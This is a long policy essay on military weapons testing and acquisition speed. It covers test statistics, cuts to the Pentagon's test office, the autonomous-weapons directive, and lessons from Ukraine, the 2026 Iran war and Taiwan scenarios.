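The most familiar purpose of testing is to find defects. Computers can replay thousands of recorded flights through new guidance software overnight, so engineers can test after every change instead of once at the end. With a cheap drone, an army can leave some of the testing to the units that use it. But a simulation only includes problems that somebody has recorded or imagined. Steckler gives the example of THAAD, an American missile defense system that began flight tests in 1995 and failed them for years. The manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system reached units in 2008, and some tests after software upgrades still failed as late as 2020.

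Preventing attacks on friendly forces is harder to automate because it depends on how several units' equipment works together. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically, that its crews had learned to trust the software, and that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in exercises. Nobody had fixed that problem before the invasion. An army that postpones such checks until after fielding will discover these problems when its own forces are killed or injured.

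Security checks are the easiest to automate. A program can scan every new version for known flaws and keep scanning after units have the software, but it may miss a new kind of flaw or one that an enemy has hidden. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed cyberattacks and enemy infiltration among the possible causes of failure. AI also increases the amount of code to check. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance for such software took effect on September 8.

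Lawyers check whether troops can use a weapon without attacking civilians indiscriminately. They can work alongside the engineers from the start, and software can keep the records they need, but they have to finish the check before the weapon is fielded because nobody can undo an unlawful attack. Small updates can matter a great deal to this check, as when Israeli officers reportedly loosened the criteria of Lavender, an AI targeting system, to include low-ranking militants.

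Testing also shows operators when to trust a system. Patriot crews trusted theirs too much. The Navy captain who delayed an AI update in 2024 had no training or doctrine to help decide whether to trust the update. Automated tests can measure how often software is wrong, but crews need practice to recognize its mistakes, and more practice after each major change. Having a person approve each attack doesn't solve this. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not amount to control when AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

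### Testing software that changes every month

Traditional testing is designed for software versions that units will use for years. If the software changes every month, last month's results may no longer apply, and the army has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

The answer depends on how rare a failure it needs to rule out. If a drone fails with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

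(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 flights without a failure, the army can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. If one failure occurs, it needs over 50 percent more flights in total to be equally confident.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | About 47 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
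| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

At 20 flights a day, 300 flights take 15 days, or half of a monthly update cycle. If each flight destroys a $500 drone, the 300 flights cost $150,000. If each destroys a $30,000 munition, they cost $9 million, and repeating them after every monthly update would cost $108 million a year.

In the Pentagon's second Gauntlet competition, 23 drone models flew 1,858 sorties, or about 81 each. Even a model that completed all 81 without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 4 percent. That rate is acceptable when choosing a strike drone, because a pilot can send another if one misses. But a nearly 4 percent chance that a drone attacks its own side is far too high, so an army should save its largest tests for failures like that.

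The formula also holds only if test flights resemble combat. Three hundred flights in clear weather without jamming provide no evidence about flying in fog or through jamming. According to Steckler, limited early testing left the Switchblade drones bought through Replicator unprepared for Russian electronic warfare, and they performed poorly in Ukraine. Enemies also look for conditions the testers missed. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

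Even an update that fixes a known problem needs testing. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, in which some cars trained on crash data swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. If each update to a drone had a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious defect that testing misses, an army that updated monthly would have a 22 percent chance of fielding at least one such defect in a year, compared with 2 percent for an army that updated annually. But smaller updates may each carry less risk, and monthly updates also let an army correct its mistakes sooner.

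Good design can reduce repeated testing. If the circuit that arms the warhead is separate from the guidance software, a new camera or radio frequency doesn't require new tests of the warhead. The effects of retraining an AI model are harder to isolate because retraining can change how the model handles images unrelated to the intended fix. Engineers can run the retrained model on old recordings to look for such changes, then check the simulated results with a smaller number of live flights.

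An army at war can also release an update to a few crews first. Ten crews each flying ten missions a day would complete 300 flights in three days, under real jamming. This is faster and more realistic than testing on a range, but those crews take the risk that testing would have removed. It works best if crews report failures honestly and can quickly go back to the old version.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

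The United States has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that oversees these tests for major weapons. Congress created it in 1983 after concerns that the services weren't testing weapons adequately and weren't telling Congress enough about them, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, which a weapon can fail even if it meets its technical specifications. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group.)

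On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. He said redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons and the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office has since regained some positions.

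| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office therefore lost two-thirds of its civilian positions, then grew back to about half the original number. Steckler's figure of a nearly 74 percent staff cut may include contractors. CBS News reported that the Pentagon also ended all the work the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, was doing for the office.

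The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, not only the staff cuts. Even with fewer programs, the office now has nearly four for each civilian position, up from three. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

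Fast programs may receive the least scrutiny. GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee programs on the middle-tier route, many of which started with immature technology. The harm from weaker oversight could take years to appear, because a defect that nobody tested for may first show up in combat.

The office may soon have more work and less money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense policy act that would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

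### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive doesn't ban such weapons. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. Every weapon must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define precisely.

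Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits. The revision added a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the review, and a working group to guide programs through it. These additions could make review faster without removing it, since a company that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers during development.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. It also requires a review every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews make sense because the technology is changing quickly, but safeguards could be dropped at each one.

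Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego as saying that the current procedures ensure weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow operators to stop them, and resist enemy manipulation. The update was due on September 3. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published, so the new version may be late or not yet public.

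Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS wants it to treat the whole chain of software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead. The choice matters for systems like Maven, in which a person orders the strike but software may have chosen what that person sees.

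The Senate committee's draft act would write the directive's review process into law. It would require ways for operators to supervise and stop these systems, records of how the systems selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The database could also make testing faster, because engineers could check for faults already found in other programs. These provisions will take effect only if the final act includes them.

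The Pentagon is also trying to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the historically lengthy process. Iran's drones make the urgency understandable, but these weapons fire into airspace that friendly aircraft also use, as Patriot missiles did in 2003.

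### Giving up old weapons too early

A new weapon can pass its tests and still leave an army weaker if the army gives up too much to fund it. Kendrick Kuo, a scholar of military innovation, made this argument in *Dangerous Changes* (2022). Kuo thinks the danger is greatest when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its leaders then gamble that a new capability will close the gap, and they fund it by cutting older ones before they have good evidence that it works. In war, the new capability may be unable to do the job alone, and the enemy can exploit the weaknesses left by the cuts.

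Kuo's main case is the British Army between the world wars, which had an empire to defend on a tight budget. It put great faith in tanks and neglected the skills needed to use them together with infantry and artillery. In North Africa, British tanks repeatedly attacked with too little support and ran into German anti-tank guns. Germany had also relied heavily on tanks, but German tanks fought closely with other arms. Some British tanks were also unreliable, so doctrine alone doesn't explain the losses. And one detailed case can't show how often innovation backfires.

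The first F-4 fighters had no built-in gun because planners expected missiles to make guns unnecessary. Most of the missiles American pilots fired in Vietnam missed, and the Air Force later bought a version with a built-in gun.

Armies now shifting money to drones face a similar choice. When Russian armored units advanced under fog in late 2025, most Ukrainian drones couldn't see them. An army that had scrapped its artillery to buy those drones would have had few other ways to stop the attack. Rapid updates don't remove this risk, because although Ukraine could add thermal cameras within weeks, an army that has disbanded its artillery brigades would need years to train new ones. Keeping the old weapons also costs money, so Kuo's argument is mainly a reason to wait for evidence before cutting them.

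### When delay kills

Waiting for evidence can also lead to deaths. Steckler writes that for a country fighting for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan died while waiting for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs.

Suppose a new jammer would save 12 soldiers a month, and testing it takes two weeks. About six soldiers whom the jammer would have saved would die during the test. Suppose also that the jammer might have a hidden defect that could kill 30 soldiers, and that testing would reliably find it. Testing would then save lives on balance only if the chance of such a defect is above 20 percent. In peacetime, nobody would die for lack of the jammer during those two weeks, so even a 1 percent chance would justify the test.

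This helps explain why Ukraine could shorten its testing and approval of drones and other unmanned systems, which took one or two years before 2022, to as little as two weeks. A failure usually has minor consequences, and a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." But most of these drones still have a human pilot, who can often notice a fault and break off the attack. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, partly because people still outperform fully autonomous systems. The soldier's approach would be much riskier for a weapon that picks its own targets, since it might attack the wrong people before anyone noticed a fault.

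Long testing doesn't guarantee safety. The Fire Scout helicopter went through six years of development and assessment, but a series of accidents in 2020 still grounded the fleet for months.

Steckler therefore wants the Pentagon to modernize testing without eliminating it. A new fighter jet may need years of evaluation, while units can test a cheap drone in the field and update it quickly. Steckler proposes clear minimum requirements, more investment in test environments and in red teams, which try to defeat a system as an enemy would, and real human authority over the use of force. Steckler also argues that trust will determine how widely troops use AI, so a rushed system that fails in front of them could slow adoption more than testing would have. This position fits the evidence better than either extreme, but it requires enough skilled testers, and the 2025 cuts reduced their number.

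### Pressure from rivals

Even governments that want careful testing may cut it if they fear that a rival will do so first. Suppose that each of two rivals gains 3 points from having the faster acquisition cycle, loses 3 from having the slower one, and loses 1 to accidents if it cuts review.

| | B keeps full review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full review | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B +2 |
| A cuts review | A +2, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

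Two rival militaries can face a prisoner's dilemma over review. Each does better by cutting it, whatever the other does, so both cut it and end up worse off than if neither had. A mistaken belief about the other side can have the same effect, and such beliefs are hard to correct because militaries usually keep their review procedures secret.

The result changes if each side loses 4 points to accidents instead of 1. Keeping full review is then better whatever the rival does, because weapons that fail often give no advantage. Armies have selfish reasons to keep the tests that find defects and prevent friendly fire. The pressure to cut is probably strongest for safeguards that mainly protect others, such as checks for harm to civilians, and for human approval of attacks, which takes time even when the weapon works perfectly.

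The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some senior defense leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. An agreement could ease this pressure by assuring each side that the other will keep the same safeguards.

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva gave themselves two years to draw up legally binding or optional rules on lethal autonomous weapons, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had called for binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

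The drafters can build on three years of work that an expert group finished in September. According to ThePrint, the text under discussion in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. That wording is almost as vague as the American directive's.

Even a precise rule would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors leave. Records of who approved each attack would provide some evidence if governments were willing to share them with their rivals.

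## What the wars show about speed and outcomes

Advocates of faster acquisition often cite the Black Sea campaign. Ukraine scuttled its only frigate soon after the 2022 invasion began, but within about two years Russia had moved most of its larger warships out of Sevastopol, the main base of its Black Sea Fleet. The land war in Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran are harder to interpret because manpower, munitions and politics changed along with the technology.

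### The Black Sea

Small Ukrainian teams changed the hulls, payloads and autonomy of their sea drones using the data each drone sent back during an attack. Clark and colleagues write that Ukraine kept the Russian fleet out of open water by improving its drones faster than Russia could respond, without ever having a wonder weapon. Missiles also did much of the damage to the fleet.

| Date | Event | Main weapon |
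|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Ukraine sinks the cruiser Moskva, the fleet's flagship | Neptune anti-ship missiles |
| October 2022 | First large raid on Sevastopol | Sea drones and aerial drones |
| August 2023 | Ukraine damages a landing ship near Novorossiysk | Sea drone |
| September 2023 | Ukraine hits a submarine and a landing ship in dry dock, then the fleet's headquarters | Western cruise missiles |
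| Early 2024 | Ukraine sinks a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship | Sea drones |
| 2025 | Ukraine shoots down Su-30 fighters | Sea drones carrying anti-aircraft missiles |

Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, mistakenly credit a sea drone with sinking the Moskva. Missiles sank the ship six months before the first large sea-drone raid. The error matters here because the Moskva was the Black Sea Fleet's biggest loss.

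Both sides kept changing their methods. Russia put barriers across harbor entrances, added guns to its ships and sent helicopters to hunt Ukraine's sea drones. Ukraine sent several drones at one ship, so that later ones could hit the hole the first had made, and then armed some against aircraft. Russia eventually copied Ukraine's sea drones, and one hit a Ukrainian reconnaissance ship near the mouth of the Danube in August 2025. By the spring of 2026, Ukraine's sea drones were carrying aerial drones that could threaten Russian radars on shore.

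These changes took time to produce results. Fifteen months passed between the October 2022 raid and the sinking of the corvette Ivanovets. An army that judged the program after six months might have cancelled it.

Geography helped Ukraine a great deal. Turkey controls the only route into the Black Sea and closed it to the warring navies in February 2022, so Russia couldn't replace a lost cruiser with one from another fleet. Ukraine also only had to make the western part of the sea too dangerous for Russian ships, which is much easier than controlling the sea. From August 2023, merchant ships could reach Ukrainian ports by staying close to the Romanian and Bulgarian coasts.

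Ukraine's naval campaign protected the grain exports that help pay for its war, but Russia could still fire cruise missiles from ships. The campaign also led to accidents. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn describe an explosion in a Romanian port after jamming sent a Ukrainian boat off course.

Speed fits this case best of the four explanations. If numbers had decided the outcome, Russia would have won, because it had far more ships. Advanced AI models contributed little to the result, since human pilots steered most of the boats. Skill also mattered, because Russian captains left ships at anchor or sailing alone, where boats could surround them. But without missiles and a closed sea, faster updates might have allowed Ukraine to carry out a series of raids without achieving a lasting change.

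### The front line

Russia took roughly 5,000 square kilometers of Ukraine in 2025, less than 1 percent of the country. In February 2026, Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometers (78 square miles) in five days, and it kept making small gains through the spring. The Council on Foreign Relations article attributes this largely to the growth of drone operations. Ukrainian drones were hitting targets 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front, and some roads that Russia had used since 2022 had become impassable.

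But Russian units also lost Starlink in February and were having trouble communicating when Ukraine attacked, so those five days can't show how much drones contributed to the advance. The following months are better evidence. *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) also concluded in July that drones at all ranges had changed the war's momentum.

By autumn the front was barely moving. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) reports that Russian forces took or consolidated about 140 square kilometers in October and lost 167, their second month of net losses. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports a net gain of just under 20 square kilometers the next month. Russia's net loss over the two months was about 7 square kilometers, roughly twice the area of Central Park.

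Other maps differ somewhat. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) counted a sixth consecutive net loss for Russia in the last week of November, which is hard to reconcile with a gain for the month. The disagreement may come from how each analyst draws the front line where small groups from both armies are intermixed. Jomini of the West considers it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas is exhausted, but Ukraine made no gains that week either. Russia has meanwhile stepped up its attacks on cities, with three consecutive daytime strikes by December 3 (Bern, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*).

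Leads in drone warfare have been brief. In December 2025, Kirichenko wrote that Russia was winning the drone war. Less than six months later, Kirichenko concluded the opposite in *From Moscow to Crimea, Ukraine is winning the drone war against Russia* (2026). The theory of speed predicts such reversals when both sides adapt, but neither lead lasted long enough to decide the war.

Manpower could matter more than any single lead. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties at 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, both records at the time. Russia was recruiting about 29,000 soldiers a month over the first nine months of the year, according to an estimate cited by Smart and Pfarrer. Ukraine has an interest in reporting high casualties, but even half its November figure would exceed that recruitment rate, though some of the wounded will return to duty.

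Drones contributed heavily to those losses, so manpower and technology are not separate causes. Molloy credits drones with about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses. These shares also depend on how much damage other weapons do. If drones caused 600 casualties in a month and artillery caused 400, the drone share would be 60 percent. If a shell shortage then cut the artillery total to 150, the drone share would rise to 80 percent even though drones still caused 600. Molloy notes that Ukraine came to rely on FPVs partly because it was short of shells.

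Fortifications also slowed Russia. Ukraine has had years to prepare the cities it calls its fortress belt, including Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* that Russia made only marginal advances around Dobropillya, which it might use to cut the roads to Kramatorsk. Cole also reports that a Ukrainian operation near Lyman stopped an attempt to surround the belt. Drones are more effective when mines and trenches have already slowed the attackers.

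Foreign money kept Ukraine's whole effort going. The European Union's planned €90 billion loan includes €6 billion for drones, and much of the rest helps keep the Ukrainian state running during the war. Ukraine has also used drones to try to cut Russia's funds. In April, Ma (2026), in *New drones are giving Ukraine a battlefield advantage*, described them as ravaging the Russian oil industry.

The land war therefore supports a modest version of the case for speed. Ukraine probably couldn't have held off Russia's larger army without constantly changing its drones, but it also had to build millions of them. Russia narrowed the gap in 2025 by copying Ukraine and using elite units such as Rubicon, but it still failed to break through.

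### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets before the ceasefire on April 8, including about 4,000 dynamic targets, which appeared after the aircraft had taken off. Fast targeting software should help most with dynamic targets.

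Hegseth announced that the campaign had achieved "every single objective". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attacks had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defense systems, sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet and hit about 90 percent of its weapons factories. These are the attacker's own estimates, and hitting a factory doesn't always put it out of use. Frank Rose, a former arms control official, cited American intelligence estimates that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles after months of strikes.

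The ceasefire collapsed on July 8. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. On December 3, Iran claimed that another oil tanker had hit a mine in the Strait of Hormuz. By then, the American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 commercial ships, and President Trump presented the blockade as a way to win without major force (CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*).

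The United States did enormous damage to Iran's navy and air defenses, but whether that counts as success depends on the aim. If the aim was also to secure free passage through the strait and a lasting settlement, the United States had achieved neither by early December. But Iran is not winning on every measure. Critical Threats' *Iran Update, December 1, 2026* (2026) describes an economy suffering from destroyed industry, the blockade and sanctions.

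The war is poor evidence that better AI models decide outcomes, because Maven's speed didn't remove Iran's ability to threaten ships in a narrow strait beside its own coast. Sea mines, one of Iran's main tools there, are older than aircraft. The war also offers little support for faster updates, because Iran got much of its leverage by switching targets, which required no new weapon.

### The price of stopping a cheap drone

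Iran's drones also put pressure on the defenders' stocks. By March 2, the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 689 of them, along with 174 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000. At the midpoint of $35,000, 689 drones would cost about $24 million.

| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost of 689 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | About $4 million | About $2.8 billion |
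| Coyote | $125,000 | $86 million |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | $2.1–3.4 million |

The table assumes one shot per drone, and no sensible defender would use Patriots against every drone. A $4 million missile can also be worth firing if it saves a radar that costs hundreds of millions. A more serious problem is that the defender may run out of missiles.

Small Wars Journal, citing CSIS estimates, reports that American forces used 1,060 to 1,430 of their 2,330 newest Patriot missiles in the first 39 days, or 27 to 37 a day. Lockheed made about 600 in 2025, or fewer than two a day. By late July CSIS estimated that the United States had used about 65 percent of its prewar Patriot inventory, according to Army Times (2026).

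Estimates for THAAD interceptors are less consistent. CSIS first estimated that the United States had used up to 290, but in July it estimated that stocks had fallen 38 percent, to between 234 and 278, which would mean the United States had used at most about 170. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* reports that none had been delivered since August 2023 and that deliveries should resume by April 2027.

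This part of the war fits the argument that numbers and industrial depth matter. It also shows where adaptation could help. Ukraine had spent years learning to stop Shaheds cheaply, and the United States asked it for help with drone defense. American forces could have bought or copied Ukraine's methods before the first attack.

### Biddle's case for continuity

Biddle argued in "Back in the Trenches", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, that new technology had not revolutionized warfare in Ukraine. His theory centers on the "modern system", methods that armies developed in 1917 and 1918 to survive machine guns and artillery. Attackers spread out, use cover and advance in small groups while other troops fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders hold several lines and keep reserves behind them. A new weapon mainly harms armies that do these things badly, so firepower can grow enormously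 without changing results much for armies that do them well.

Biddle's main evidence is that similar technology produced very different results. In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured much of the Kharkiv region within days. In the summer of 2023 it attacked in Zaporizhzhia with better Western equipment and made little progress. Russia had defended Kharkiv lightly, but in Zaporizhzhia it had deep minefields, several lines of trenches and reserves. He also points out that heavy tank losses are not new. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of that year.

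FPV drones became widespread only after Biddle's article, and they could weaken its argument. Dispersal protects soldiers from shells that land at random, but a drone can follow one person into a trench. Drones also make concealment harder. Molloy reports that they now supply 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. Zagorodnyuk describes a phase of the war defined more by technological competition than by territorial gains.

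Biddle could reply that armies are responding as his theory predicts. Russian troops now infiltrate in very small groups, and analysts count the ground they reach separately from the ground Russia controls. The front also moves slowly, as it did for most of the First World War. The disagreement is over whether a highly skilled army could still break through drones and fortifications. Neither army in Ukraine has shown that it can, but neither has had secure control of the air or enough time to train large formations.

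The theories also overlap, because if methods decide battles, an army benefits from changing its methods quickly. Biddle thinks the basic methods have lasted a century, so an army should spend its time mastering them, while Clark and colleagues want doctrine to change between engagements. An army could do both by keeping its basic infantry training constant and changing how its drone crews work, though new recruits would have limited time to learn both.

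### Drones against air defenses

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, is the most detailed skeptical study of drones. They tested claims that drones favor the attacker, help weak states against strong ones and make close combat unnecessary. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where many observers credited Turkish drones with decisive effects.

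Calcara and colleagues found that drones did best against air defenses that were old, badly coordinated or poorly operated. In 2020 Azerbaijan flew old biplanes as decoys to make Armenian air defenses reveal their positions, then attacked those defenses. Calcara and colleagues call this a contest between hiders and finders, won by the side that avoids detection while finding the enemy. That takes radar, electronic warfare, trained crews and good planning as well as drones.

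The early war in Ukraine supported the study's findings. Turkish TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks, but became much less useful once Russia organized its air defenses. However, the study dealt mainly with drones like the TB2, which cost millions of dollars and fly high enough for radar to detect. First-person-view (FPV) drones fly low and cost less than almost any missile that could stop them. If a defender shoots down 80 percent of a thousand cheap drones, 200 still get through.

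The study's central idea of a contest between hiding and finding still applies to the cheaper drones. Russia changes the antennas on its Gerans to get past jammers, and Ukraine attacks radar sites so that its other drones can fly deeper. The study's broader conclusion applies less well today, because an attacker can now tolerate having most of its drones found and destroyed.

### The case for attrition

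Alex Vershinin, a retired American officer, argued in *The Attritional Art of War* (RUSI, 2024) that states win long wars by replacing soldiers, weapons and leaders faster than the enemy can destroy them. In his view, they should prefer equipment that ordinary factories can build in quantity, and shouldn't depend on advanced weapons made in small numbers or armies that take years to train. He also argued against using their best troops in early offensives to gain land.

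Ukraine's drone production and the Patriot shortage both fit the argument that quantity matters more than fast updates. Ukraine's drone production grew from thousands in 2022 to millions in 2025, and no monthly update could have made one drone as useful as several hundred. But Russia has roughly four times Ukraine's population and more conventional weapons, so simple attrition should have favored Russia more clearly by the fifth year of the war. Ukraine stayed in the fight partly by finding a weapon that let it use cheap machines to kill or wound Russian soldiers.

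Ukraine then needed mass production to make that trade matter and regular updates to keep it working. Ten excellent new drones may test well but are too few to affect a war, while an army with a million obsolete drones may lose most of them to enemy defenses. The right balance between numbers and updates depends on how the enemy responds, as in the earlier model of the Swan and the Finch.

### Would the lesson hold for Taiwan?

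A war over Taiwan might leave much less time to adapt. Ukraine receives supplies by road and rail from its western neighbors, and its workshops are spread across a large country. Taiwan is an island that China could surround. The strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so a typical FPV drone couldn't cross it. Most small drones would have to be on the island, or on ships nearby, before the fighting started.

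CSIS ran 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). In most of them, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing but lost very large numbers of ships and aircraft. American forces typically ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week, so a factory that improved the missile in week four would be little help.

A blockade of Taiwan could last much longer. CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025) and found that energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Without resupply, its natural gas would last about 10 days, its coal about seven weeks and its oil about 20 weeks. War games give a rough idea of how much time each side might have, but they don't predict wars, and their designers choose many of the assumptions.

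| Length of war | Complete two-week cycles | Complete six-week cycles | Complete six-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 years | 52 | 17 | 4 |

In the three-week war, only the fastest force would receive even one update, with a week left to use it. Stocks, training and the quality of the weapons already fielded would matter far more than update speed. In the 20-week blockade, a force with a two-week cycle could update its drones ten times if it could still get parts.

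The first software update of a war might be unusually valuable. Militaries hide some of their radio frequencies and jamming methods in peacetime so that the enemy can't prepare for them, so both sides would probably find in the first few days that some of their equipment didn't work as expected. If American engineers could send corrected software to every unit within 48 hours, that update could matter more than years of small improvements. The force would need the people, approvals and secure connections in place before the war began.

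Ukraine's success at sea is encouraging for Taiwan, because an invasion fleet has to come to the defender. Taiwan could hide missiles and sea drones along its coast and attack ships as they approach. But China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, its aircraft would operate close to home, and no foreign government could block its reinforcements as Turkey blocked Russia's. China could also watch the Black Sea campaign and prepare its defenses.

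The war with Iran has reduced the stocks that a short war would depend on. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, after buying an average of 86 a year over the past decade, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*. CSIS expects replacing them to take until 2030 or 2031. New Patriot missiles take about three and a half years to deliver. CSIS thought the United States had enough munitions for the war with Iran, and worried mainly about another major war before the stocks recover.

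Planners shouldn't assume that a war over Taiwan would be short. Russia expected to take Kyiv within days, but the war went on for years. If China's first landing failed and neither government accepted defeat, the war could turn into a long contest of production and adaptation, and China's factories would give it a huge advantage. The United States and Taiwan need large stocks to survive the first month, and a system for changing and replacing weapons if the war lasts more than a year.

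### The five countries compared

The cycle times below describe different stages of acquisition and different kinds of weapon, so they don't form a ranking.

| Country | Cycle times | Scale | Combat feedback | Main bottleneck | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Small changes in weeks to months; about six weeks to deliver a drone that isn't in stock | About 4 million unmanned systems in 2025 | Constant and direct, from hundreds of units | Money | Good on orders and deliveries, weaker on effects; mostly official figures |
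| Russia | New Geran antennas every two to three months at the fastest; at least two years for a suitable jet airframe | Millions of small drones a year; almost 1,000 long-range drones in one night | Constant, but concentrated in elite units | Recruits and Chinese parts | Moderate; wreckage, leaked documents and Ukrainian intelligence |
| United States | About 12 years for a major program; 21 months for LUCAS; six months between Gauntlets | 13,440 of 22,320 first-round FPVs delivered by August 2026 | Some from the Middle East, otherwise mostly tests | Production funding and parts made outside China | Strong for major programs, thinner for new drone offices |
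| Israel | At least five months for the 2025 FPV tender; about two months to field new radars in 2026 | FPV orders in the thousands | Quick and personal, through reservists | Acting on warnings; American munitions | Moderate; press reports and anonymous officials |
| China | Six years from first flight to service for the J-20; deadlines of three to six months on many small AI projects | Most of the world's small commercial drones; military numbers unclear | Little of its own; some through Russia | Lack of combat experience and unreliable internal reporting | Weak; public contracts and foreign estimates |
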